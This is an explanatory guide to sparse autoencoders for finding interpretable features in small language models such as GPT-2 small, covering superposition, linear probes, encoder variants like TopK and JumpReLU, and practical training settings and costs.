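# Sparse autoencoders as a beginner's tool for finding features in small language models

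## Activations, features and why neurons are hard to read

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of active units. Researchers hope that each unit stands for something a person can recognise, such as French text or the start of a web address. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Sparse autoencoders became the most popular tool in the field after Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied one to a very small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Researchers have since lowered their expectations, because simpler methods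 did as well or better in several practical tests. The autoencoder is still one of the first techniques newcomers learn, usually on small models.

### One token's path through GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Hugging Face, whose software library many people use to run it, lists its default sizes as 12 layers, 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

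Suppose the model reads "The cat sat on the" and has to predict the next token. For the last token, "the", it looks up 768 numbers in a table and adds 768 more that encode the token's position. The sum is a vector, which then passes through 12 layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at "the" can include information about "cat" and "sat". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, usually called an MLP layer, works on each token separately. Each part reads the current vector, computes 768 numbers and adds them to it. After 24 such additions, the model converts the final vector into 50,257 scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest score is its best guess.

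The running vector is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel through which all the layers pass information, and it does no processing of its own. An activation is the model's vector for one token at one layer, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 activations at every layer.

The MLP layer multiplies the 768 numbers of the stream by a matrix of weights to get 3,072 numbers, pushes the negative ones to roughly zero, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get back to 768. Each of the 3,072 units in the middle is a neuron, and a neuron fires when its output is clearly above zero. The fourfold widening is typical of transformers, and it means that far more neurons write to the stream than the stream has dimensions. By the start of GPT-2 small's seventh layer, 18,432 neurons have written to 768 dimensions, which is 24 neurons per dimension.

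### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the text that researchers think the model represents, such as "this passage is in French". They usually assume that the model represents it as a direction in the space of activations. The dot product measures how far an activation reaches in a given direction. To calculate it, you multiply the activation vector and the direction vector entry by entry and add up the results.

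Three dimensions are enough to show this. Let the direction for French be (0.6, 0.8, 0), a vector of length 1, and let a token in a French sentence have the activation (2, 1, −1). The dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2, so French is present with strength 2. A token in an English sentence might have the activation (−4, 3, 5). That vector is much longer, but its dot product with the French direction is −2.4 + 2.4 + 0 = 0.

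Feature directions also add together. If a token is part of a question in French, its activation should contain some amount of the French direction plus some amount of the question direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation with this property linear and cite the arithmetic of word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Linearity only requires the activation to be a sum of the feature directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. Detecting a feature in the text can still take any amount of nonlinear computation.

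The assumption is useful but probably not entirely true. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that some quantities in language models lie along curves and that some concepts take up several dimensions. Researchers also have no agreed definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three candidates and committed to none.

A neuron is a direction too. In the 3,072-dimensional space inside the MLP layer, the 17th neuron corresponds to the vector with a 1 in 17th place and zeros elsewhere. These axes are special because the step that removes negative values acts on each neuron separately. This gives features some reason to line up with neurons, so a neuron might well mean something. The residual stream has no special axes. If the whole space were rotated, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match,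 the model would make the same predictions. It therefore makes little sense to ask what the 300th number in the stream means.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, respond to curves and little else. But another neuron in the same network fires for both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and this mixing seems to be worse in language models. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. How far that description holds came into dispute in 2026, when Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoders.

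When a polysemantic neuron fires, an observer learns little, because the cause could be a citation or a line of Korean. The best-known explanation for such neurons is the superposition hypothesis. A space of 768 dimensions holds at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, which seems far too few for everything a language model has to track. According to the hypothesis, networks represent more features than this by letting their directions overlap slightly.

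A space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that overlap only slightly. The dot product of two random directions of length 1 in 768 dimensions is a sum of 768 small positive and negative terms that mostly cancel, so its typical size is only 1/√768, or about 0.036. For comparison, perpendicular directions give 0, identical ones give 1, and random directions in a flat plane typically give about 0.71. A standard probability argument shows that n dimensions can hold at least e^(nε²/4) directions with no two overlapping by more than ε. For n = 768 and ε = 0.3, that is about 32 million directions, and doubling the number of dimensions squares the count.

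In superposition, features interfere with each other, so reading one feature with a dot product also picks up a trace of every other feature present. If k other features are present at strength 1, in random directions, the false reading for an absent feature is typically about √(k/768). With 8 features present it is 0.10, which is easy to distinguish from a true reading of 1. With 200 it is 0.51, and with 768 it is as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at any one token. This is plausible for text, because most tokens have nothing to do with Korean or with HTTP requests.

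Shi and colleagues consider the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. One feature pushes the number up to +1 and the other pushes it down to −1, so its sign shows which is present. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each appears independently on 1 token in 100, that happens on 1 token in 10,000, whereas a model that used the number for only one feature would miss the other on 1 token in 100. Three features can similarly share a plane, at angles of 120 degrees. When one is present at strength 1, the other two read −0.5, and setting negative readings to zero recovers the correct values exactly. When all three are present at equal strength, they sum to zero, and no method can distinguish this from none being present.

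Networks can learn such arrangements by themselves. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to compress a list of artificial feature values x into fewer dimensions and then restore it. The network computes h = Wx and reconstructs x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training penalises the squared error on each feature in proportion to an importance that the researchers assign. With five features and two dimensions, when the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features sparser, so that each was present less often, the network stored more of them, at first as pairs pointing in opposite directions and finally all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more than two features.

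That settles the question for toy networks, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence than they look. Two perpendicular features at 45 degrees to the neuron axes will make both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap.

Training can favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example in which four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, are each followed by a different token, and a single neuron is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in that case but has to guess among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82.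 If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.69, so the neuron with two meanings gives the better model. Because of this result, the team gave up on building networks with readable neurons and turned to decomposing ordinary networks after training.

How to separate the features depends on why they are mixed. If they were only rotated away from the neurons, a suitable rotation would recover them, and 768 directions would be enough for 768 dimensions. Under superposition there are more features than dimensions, so no rotation can recover them all, and the list of directions has to be longer than 768.

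### Dictionary learning and linear probes

Dictionary learning searches for such a list. It takes a large set of unlabeled activations and looks for a set of directions, called the dictionary, such that every activation is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. The idea comes from sparse coding, which the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied to photographs of natural scenes in 1996. Their algorithm learned small edge-like patterns similar to those that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

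Even when the dictionary is known, finding the right few members for a given activation means recovering a long list of numbers from a shorter one. This is possible only because nearly all the numbers on the long list are zero, and the exact problem is NP-hard, which in practice rules out exact solutions at scale. A sparse autoencoder approximates the solution with less computation. Its units are called latents, and each is only a candidate for a feature. Bricken and colleagues call these units features, while Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) call them neurons in Google's beginner's guide, *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*.

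Someone who already knows which property to look for can use an easier method, the linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on labelled activations. To build one for French, a researcher collects sentences marked French or not French, records the model's activations at one layer, and fits a direction w and a constant b so that the score w·x + b is high for French and low for everything else. Fitting takes seconds on an ordinary computer. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really boring technique" that works.

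A successful probe shows that the property can be read from the activation, but not that the model uses it. A failed probe is also ambiguous. Shi and colleagues show that when two features share one number, the best linear readout captures only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while a readout with a ReLU recovers them almost perfectly.

Comparisons between probes and latents usually report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, if a French-language classifier gives three French sentences scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two English sentences scores of 0.5 and 0.2, the French sentence scores higher in five of the six French-English pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Calculating the AUC doesn't require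 choosing a cut-off score.

A high AUC can still be misleading if the test examples are too similar to the training examples. For example, a probe trained to detect French using French news and English chat messages may have learned to detect news instead. Out-of-distribution testing can reveal this by using a different kind of test data, such as French chat messages and English news.

### The small models

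Four models come up again and again in introductory work.

| Model | Developer | Layers | Dimensions of the residual stream | Neurons per MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model of *Towards Monosemanticity* | Anthropic | 1 | 128 | 512 |
| Pythia-70M | EleutherAI | 6 | 512 | 2,048 |
| GPT-2 small | OpenAI | 12 | 768 | 3,072 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Google DeepMind | 26 | 2,304 | 9,216 |

None of these models is near the frontier, but that hardly matters for learning. According to the online *Model Selection Guide*, GPT-2 small needs about 1 gigabyte of memory and runs fast even without a graphics card, so a beginner can try an idea and see the result within minutes. Beginners can also skip training an autoencoder. Neuronpedia, an open-source website for browsing the insides of language models, offers ready-made autoencoders for Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, with a page for each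 latent that lists the texts that activate it most strongly.

By late 2026 the site also covered newer models of similar size, including Gemma-3-270M and Qwen3.5-0.8B. The older models remain useful partly because their teaching material is better. For example, the page for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models, directs newcomers to the demonstration built on Gemma 2. Small models have gaps that a beginner can misread. GPT-2 small has learned few facts, and none later than 2019, so a search for a latent about an obscure person may find nothing simply because the model never learned about them.

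## How a sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into latents

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list as closely as it can. Two formulas describe the whole network, with x for the activation, z for the list and x̂ for the reconstruction:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. In the first version researchers used, f is the ReLU. W_enc and W_dec are matrices of weights, b_enc and b_dec are vectors of constants, and training determines all four.

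For GPT-2 small, the activation x has 768 entries. Suppose z has 6,144, one for each latent. The autoencoder then has a width of 6,144 and an expansion factor of 8. W_enc has a row of 768 numbers for each latent, and multiplying W_enc by x takes the dot product of each row with x. Adding the latent's entry in b_enc to its dot product gives the latent's reading.

If the reading is positive, the latent fires and the reading becomes its value in z. Otherwise its value is zero. Like a linear probe, a latent detects things using a direction and a constant, but it is learned without labelled examples.

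Each latent has a decoder direction, which is a column of 768 numbers in W_dec. The decoder multiplies each direction by the latent's value, sums the results, and adds b_dec, which is the same for every token. If 40 latents fire on a token, the reconstruction is b_dec plus 40 scaled directions, and the other 6,104 latents contribute nothing. Forty latents are few enough for a person to look up one by one. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token.

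Published code often subtracts b_dec from x before encoding. This doesn't change what the network can compute, because W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc equals W_enc x plus a different constant. Google DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders with the subtraction and merged it into the encoder's constants afterwards.

### What training minimises

Training runs a large set of activations through the autoencoder and adjusts the weights to lower a loss. The two papers that established the method in 2023, one by Bricken and colleagues and the other by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used the same one:

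loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 norm of z multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of z's entries, which here is just the sum of the latents' values because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Researchers use it as a substitute for the number of latents that fire, which they want to keep low. That number changes in jumps, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow, whereas the L1 norm does.

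Training needs both the squared error and the sparsity penalty. Minimising the penalty alone would leave every latent at zero. If training minimised only the squared error, the latents could reconstruct the activation perfectly and still be as hard to read as its coordinates. For example, 1,536 latents could copy an activation with 768 coordinates by using two latents for each coordinate, one for its positive part and one for its negative part. About 768 latents would then fire on every token.

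The reconstruction and sparsity terms together don't guarantee readable latents, because the loss doesn't measure whether a latent is meaningful. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) gives an extreme example. An infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent per token, by having a latent for every possible activation. It would be a lookup table with no structure. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working but found none satisfactory, so they also inspected latents by hand.

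The L1 penalty can also fall without the latents becoming sparser. Dividing every encoder weight and constant by 10 and multiplying every decoder direction by 10 leaves the reconstruction and the set of active latents unchanged, but cuts the penalty to a tenth. Training would shift the weights in this way if nothing prevented it. The usual remedy is to rescale every decoder direction to length 1 after each update. Another is to multiply each latent's value in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, so that shrinking the encoder and enlarging the decoder no longer lowers the penalty. Unit length also makes values easier to interpret, because a value of 3 means a contribution of length 3 for any latent.

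### A worked example in two dimensions

In the earlier case of three features in a plane, the decoder directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two different directions is −0.5, and all three add up to zero. Suppose the encoder is the decoder transposed, so that each latent detects the same direction it writes, and the constants are zero.

For x = 2d₁, the readings are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the code is (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is exact.

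Now suppose two features are present, so that x = d₁ + d₂. The first latent's reading is 0.5, the sum of 1 from d₁ and −0.5 from d₂. The second latent's reading is also 0.5, and the third's is −1. The code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the reconstruction is 0.5d₁ + 0.5d₂, which points in the right direction but has half the length. The squared error is 0.25. The error comes from the encoder rather than the dictionary, because the code (1, 1, 0) would have reconstructed x exactly with the same two latents.

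A better encoder can sometimes fix this kind of interference. If the only directions were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the first latent could use the encoder row (1, −0.75). This row's dot product with the first direction is 1 and with the second is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the second feature would not affect the first latent. This is one reason to let encoder rows differ from decoder directions.

No such row exists for three directions in a plane. To give the right value for every mixture of two features, the first latent's row would need a dot product of 1 with d₁ and 0 with both d₂ and d₃. Those dot products add up to 1, but they must add up to 0 because the three directions do. The same problem arises whenever the other directions span the space, as thousands of directions in 768 dimensions normally do. In that case, the overlaps and errors are usually much smaller than in the plane.

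The encoder computes every latent in one step, without taking account of which others fire. A method that takes several steps can correct the resulting errors. For x = d₁ + d₂, it encodes x as before, subtracts the reconstruction, encodes the remainder and adds the result to the code, setting negative values to zero. As it repeats these steps, the first two values go from 0.5 to 0.75, then to 0.875, and approach 1. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the encoder as a shortcut for this kind of repeated calculation, useful when the dataset is large and the dictionary is much wider than the activation.

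Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger methods but chose the weak encoder because it scales to billions of activations and because they worried that a stronger method might recover features the language model cannot access. The encoder is similar in form to an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating features.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions to check what an autoencoder had learned. One design they tested, matching pursuit, picks latents one at a time and subtracts each contribution before picking the next. It reconstructed the activations better but was worse at learning the true features, because it used the overlaps between features to reduce the error. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues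 (2026), likewise notes that a more accurate encoding doesn't establish that the latents are the intended features.

### The two papers of 2023

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had already proposed using sparse autoencoders to take features out of superposition, in an interim report that motivated Cunningham and colleagues. The two 2023 papers then tested the idea on language models within weeks of each other.

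| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Mainly Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | A one-layer transformer |
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream | The 512 neurons of the MLP layer |
| Text | The Pile, a large public collection | The Pile |
| Training activations | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Width | Twice the activation's dimension in the main comparison | 512 to 131,072; mostly 4,096 |
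| Encoder and decoder | One shared matrix | Separate matrices |

Each of Cunningham and colleagues' training runs took less than an hour on a single graphics card. They used automated interpretation to measure how readable the latents were. They gave GPT-4 text on which a latent fired strongly, and it wrote a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's values on other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. They compared the latents with the coordinates of the residual stream, with random directions, and with directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA).

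The latents scored far higher in the model's early layers. By the fifth of six layers they scored the same as ICA, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. Scores also varied widely between latents. The first five in one dictionary ranged from 0.57, for a latent that responded mainly to the number 5, to −0.11, for one that GPT-4 described as responding to "actions performed by a subject or object".

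A second experiment tested whether the latents affect the model's behaviour. Pythia-410M had to complete sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer is a name from earlier in the text. The researchers replaced the values of some latents with their values from a version of the sentence with a different name, and measured how far the model's prediction moved towards the new answer. They needed to change fewer latents than PCA components to get the same effect. This advantage disappeared when they trained the dictionary without a sparsity penalty, which suggests that it came from sparsity and not just from having more directions.

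The residual stream has no neurons, so the main comparison was with coordinates that nobody expected to be very interpretable. On MLP layers, which do have neurons, Cunningham and colleagues found that many latents were easier to interpret than the neurons, but many others never fired.

Bricken and colleagues compared how interpretable latents and neurons are. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, scored examples without knowing whether they came from a latent or a neuron. The examples covered the full range of activation strengths, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning when only its strongest examples are shown. Jermyn scored 412 ranges of activation strength from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 meant quite interpretable, and 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form a guess.

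They also gave Anthropic's model Claude a description of each latent or neuron and had it predict which tokens the unit makes more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, while random guessing would be right 50% of the time. This is useful evidence because the autoencoder's training doesn't involve the language model's output.

Latents were much easier to interpret than neurons in this model, but one person did the human scoring, and a one-layer transformer is an easy case. Its MLP layer affects the output almost linearly, which makes features more likely to be directions. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged this and cited the work on deeper models as support. That work does find readable latents, but their advantage shrinks in the later layers.

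### L1 shrinkage

Both papers used a ReLU and an L1 penalty, and this combination makes the latents' values too small. In the earlier example, x = 2d₁, if only the first latent fires, with value a, the loss is (2 − a)² + λa. Its slope is zero when 2(2 − a) = λ, so the best value is a = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, this is 1.8, where the squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.72. The total of 0.76 is lower than the loss at the exact answer, 2, which has no squared error but a penalty of 0.8.

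In L1 shrinkage, the penalty lowers every value by the same amount, λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 0.1 disappears, which may be what the researcher wants, but a feature of strength 0.5 drops to 0.3, a 40% loss with no gain in sparsity.

Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage in trained autoencoders by keeping the decoder and the set of firing latents fixed and searching for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. For ReLU autoencoders, these values were on average larger than the encoder's, as expected. Using them removed only part of the ReLU autoencoders' disadvantage against a newer design, so training with the penalty probably also produces worse directions or worse choices of which latents fire.

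The ReLU causes a related problem. Suppose a latent's reading is about 2 when its feature is present and anywhere up to 0.3 when it is absent, because of interference from other features. With a plain ReLU, the latent often fires when the feature is absent. Lowering its constant by 0.3 stops this but also reduces a true reading of 2 to 1.7. In a ReLU, the same constant affects both whether the latent fires and how strongly, while the later rules control these separately.

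### Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

The rules differ in which readings they keep. The table applies them to invented readings of four latents on two tokens. Token A has several strong readings and token B has only one.

| Rule | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, −0.5 |
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0 |
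| BatchTopK with k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with thresholds 0.5, 0.5, 1.0, 0.1 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0.2 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 |

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) splits the encoder into two paths, one that determines which latents fire and one that estimates their values. The L1 penalty applies only to the first path, so it no longer shrinks the values. The first path's on-off step has no useful slope, so training needs an extra term in the loss, and each training step takes about 50% more compute. The two paths share their directions and differ only in scale and constants, which limits the number of parameters.

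On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, the gated version needed about half as many firing latents to reconstruct activations similarly well. The researchers gave the ReLU autoencoders 50% more latents to keep the training compute comparable, since ReLU autoencoders of the same size take less compute to train. In a small blinded study, people found the latents of both kinds about equally interpretable.

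**TopK** autoencoders keep the k largest readings and set the rest to zero, an idea Gao and colleagues took from earlier work by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey. Because this rule guarantees sparsity, the loss is only the squared error, and no penalty shrinks the readings. The researcher also chooses the L0 directly, whereas with a penalty, finding the λ that gives the desired L0 takes several training runs. Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 small, and one with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

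TopK's drawback is that it gives every token exactly k latents, however simple or complicated the token is. In the table, it drops a reading of 0.9 on token A and keeps one of 0.2 on token B. Gao and colleagues themselves thought this was probably not the best choice. The right k is also unknown for a real model, and a wrong one can make TopK miss many features. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 but only 23.4% at k = 50.

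**BatchTopK.** *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens. In a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k largest readings wherever they occur, so k becomes the average number of latents kept per token. In the paper's autoencoder, the number of firing latents ranged from 1 to more than 80 per token. The lowest counts were on the marker that opens a text, where the activation contains little information.

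During normal use, a token's code shouldn't depend on the other tokens in its batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the rule with a fixed threshold, which they estimate by averaging the smallest value the rule keeps in each of many batches.

On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU. On Gemma-2-2B it again had the lowest reconstruction error, but JumpReLU usually did less damage to the model's predictions when its reconstructions replaced the original activations. The researchers didn't test whether people could interpret the latents.

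**JumpReLU** gives each latent its own threshold, learned during training. A reading above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) combined JumpReLU with a penalty applied directly to the number of latents that fire, so the loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of latents that fire).

For x = 2d₁ and λ = 0.4, firing adds a penalty of 0.4 whatever the latent's value, so the best value is the exact one, 2. Leaving the latent at zero would give a squared error of 4. In this simple case, firing lowers the loss only if the square of the latent's value is greater than λ, so the ideal threshold is √0.4, or about 0.63. Values below the threshold are set to zero, and the rest are left unchanged.

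The thresholds are hard to train because moving one slightly changes nothing for most tokens, so an ordinary gradient is zero. But across the dataset, a few readings lie close to the threshold, and moving it past them changes the average loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this change from the readings in a narrow window around the threshold. The threshold goes up if the latent's weakest firings reduce the squared error by less than λ, and down if they reduce it by more.

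On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU gave better reconstructions than the gated version and matched or slightly beat TopK. A few of its latents fired on more than 10% of tokens and tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the latents in an autoencoder with about 131,000. When the gated version's two paths share their directions, its encoder is mathematically a JumpReLU encoder.

Like the L1 penalty, the original JumpReLU loss doesn't let the researcher choose the L0. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind replaced the JumpReLU loss's sparsity penalty with one that grows with the squared distance between the L0 and a target, and added another penalty on latents that fire too often.

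### What people use in 2026

BatchTopK and JumpReLU are now the usual choices. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe them as nearly equivalent and as the state of the art. Individual researchers seem to prefer BatchTopK. Adam Karvonen, who works on the training library dictionary_learning, recommends it as a default. According to the 2025 post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, most practitioners avoided JumpReLU because BatchTopK was much easier to train, but a newer training recipe from Anthropic makes JumpReLU practical again.

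Teams that publish large collections more often choose JumpReLU. All the autoencoders in Gemma Scope 2 use it, with widths from about 16,000 to a million and target L0 values from 10 to 150. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adopted it for the Qwen3 models, citing its slight advantage in earlier comparisons. The difference is small for someone who downloads a finished autoencoder, because a BatchTopK autoencoder runs as a JumpReLU one with the same threshold for every latent.

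The older rules are still in use. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, used plain TopK to avoid shrinkage. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained ReLU autoencoders alongside BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK, a variant that trains nested dictionaries together. OpenMOSS's *Train SAEs*, a guide to training on Pythia-160M, starts beginners with a ReLU because it is simpler, though it notes that modern autoencoders often use JumpReLU or BatchTopK.

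## Training on a small model, and the latents that never fire

Training a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small takes an hour or two on one data-centre graphics card, and free libraries supply nearly all the code. The researcher chooses which activations to study, collects them from a large amount of text, brings them to a common scale, picks the training settings, trains the autoencoder, and checks the result. The example autoencoder has 24,576 latents, 32 for each of the model's 768 dimensions. Its encoder and decoder each have 24,576 × 768 weights, for a total of about 37.7 million weights, a little under a third as many as GPT-2 small has.

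### Preparing the activations

Most people start with the residual stream, because it contains everything the earlier layers have written. The output of a single MLP or attention layer contains only what that layer adds. For GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues chose layer 8, three quarters of the way through. They wanted a layer that had many features but was not yet specialised for predicting the next token, and early tests on the last layer gave worse results. Libraries usually count layers from zero, so "layer 8" is the ninth.

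The training text matters as much as the layer. An autoencoder trained on text without any Korean can't learn a latent for Korean. A common choice is OpenWebText, a public recreation of the set of web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

The next step is to run the model over the text, record the activations and shuffle them. Tokens from one passage share a topic and a style, so a batch from a single passage would represent the data poorly. Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million passages, kept 250 tokens from each and shuffled them. They also found it important not to use any activation twice.

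Storing 500 million activations from GPT-2 small takes about 1.5 terabytes, because each activation has 768 numbers of 4 bytes each. Training code therefore usually keeps a buffer of activations in memory. It runs the model on some text, shuffles the new activations with those already in the buffer, trains on part of them, and refills the space.

Activations also need a common scale, because the effect of the settings depends on it. If every activation were ten times as long, the squared error would be a hundred times as large but the L1 penalty only ten times, so the same λ would have a tenth of its former effect. There are two usual ways to rescale. One multiplies all activations by the same constant, which sets their average length. *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide for the open-source library SAELens, recommends this for all autoencoders. The other rescales each activation separately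 to length 1, as Gao and colleagues did after subtracting the average of its entries. The choice matters a great deal when a few activations are abnormally long.

### Settings and cost

Published runs are a good source of starting values. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B to compare them with partly random ones. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained much narrower autoencoders on ten language models, including GPT-2 small. The table compares their settings with those of the sample run in the SAELens guide. All three used the Adam optimiser or a close variant, with about 4,100 activations per batch.

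| | SAELens sample run | Delisle and Tan, GPT-2 small | Korznikov and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | MLP output of a one-layer model | Residual stream, layer 6 | Residual stream, layer 12 |
| Latents | 16,384 | 3,072 | 73,728 |
| Sparsity | L1 penalty | TopK, k = 64 | L0 from 80 to 320 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| Longest passage, in tokens | 256 | 128 | 512 |
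| Activations used in training | 123 million | 82 million draws from 5 million | 500 million |

For 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small, BatchTopK with k between 32 and 64 and a learning rate of about 0.0003 is a reasonable first attempt. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate that still works is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of latents, so an autoencoder with four times as many latents needs half the learning rate. On GPT-2 small, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.6, so four times as many latents need about 2.3 times as many tokens.

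JumpReLU is a poor choice for a short first run. SAELens recommends training it on at least 2 billion tokens with the default settings, and ideally 4 billion. According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a run with Google DeepMind's original recipe looks broken for about the first billion tokens, because the L0 hardly drops and raising the penalty seems to do nothing. A beginner who stopped at 500 million tokens would probably mistake this for a bug.

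Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train each autoencoder on 500 million tokens, using a single A100, a data-centre card with 80 gigabytes of memory. Their autoencoders had three times as many latents as the GPT-2 example and three times as many dimensions, so they had nine times as many weights. GPT-2 small is also about a twentieth the size of Gemma-2-2B. If training time fell in proportion to the autoencoder's weights, the GPT-2 run would take about 80 minutes. The time spent reading text and moving data wouldn't fall in proportion, so two hours is a safer guess.

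During training, the researcher should watch the L0, the explained variance and the number of dead latents (those that never or almost never fire), all of which SAELens logs. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the squared distance of the activations from their mean. It is 0 for an autoencoder that always outputs the mean and 1 for a perfect one. The SAELens guide warns that autoencoders often train badly in bfloat16, a compact number format that saves memory, so 32-bit numbers are the safer default.

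Bricken and colleagues also plotted a histogram of how often each latent fires, on a logarithmic scale, and used it to compare runs quickly. They looked at how many latents fell into the main group and how rarely the least active of them fired. The histogram shows more than the L0, which is only an average.

### When to download one instead

Google DeepMind trained more than 400 autoencoders for the original Gemma Scope, a collection for the Gemma 2 models, using 4 to 16 billion tokens for each. This took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, an amount nobody with one graphics card can match.

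Training an autoencoder makes sense when none exists for the model and layer, when the research is about training itself, or when the aim is to learn how the method works. For chat models, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a March 2025 report on experiments at Google DeepMind, recommend taking an autoencoder trained on ordinary text and training it a little further on chat data. In their classification tests, this did about as well as training from scratch on chats.

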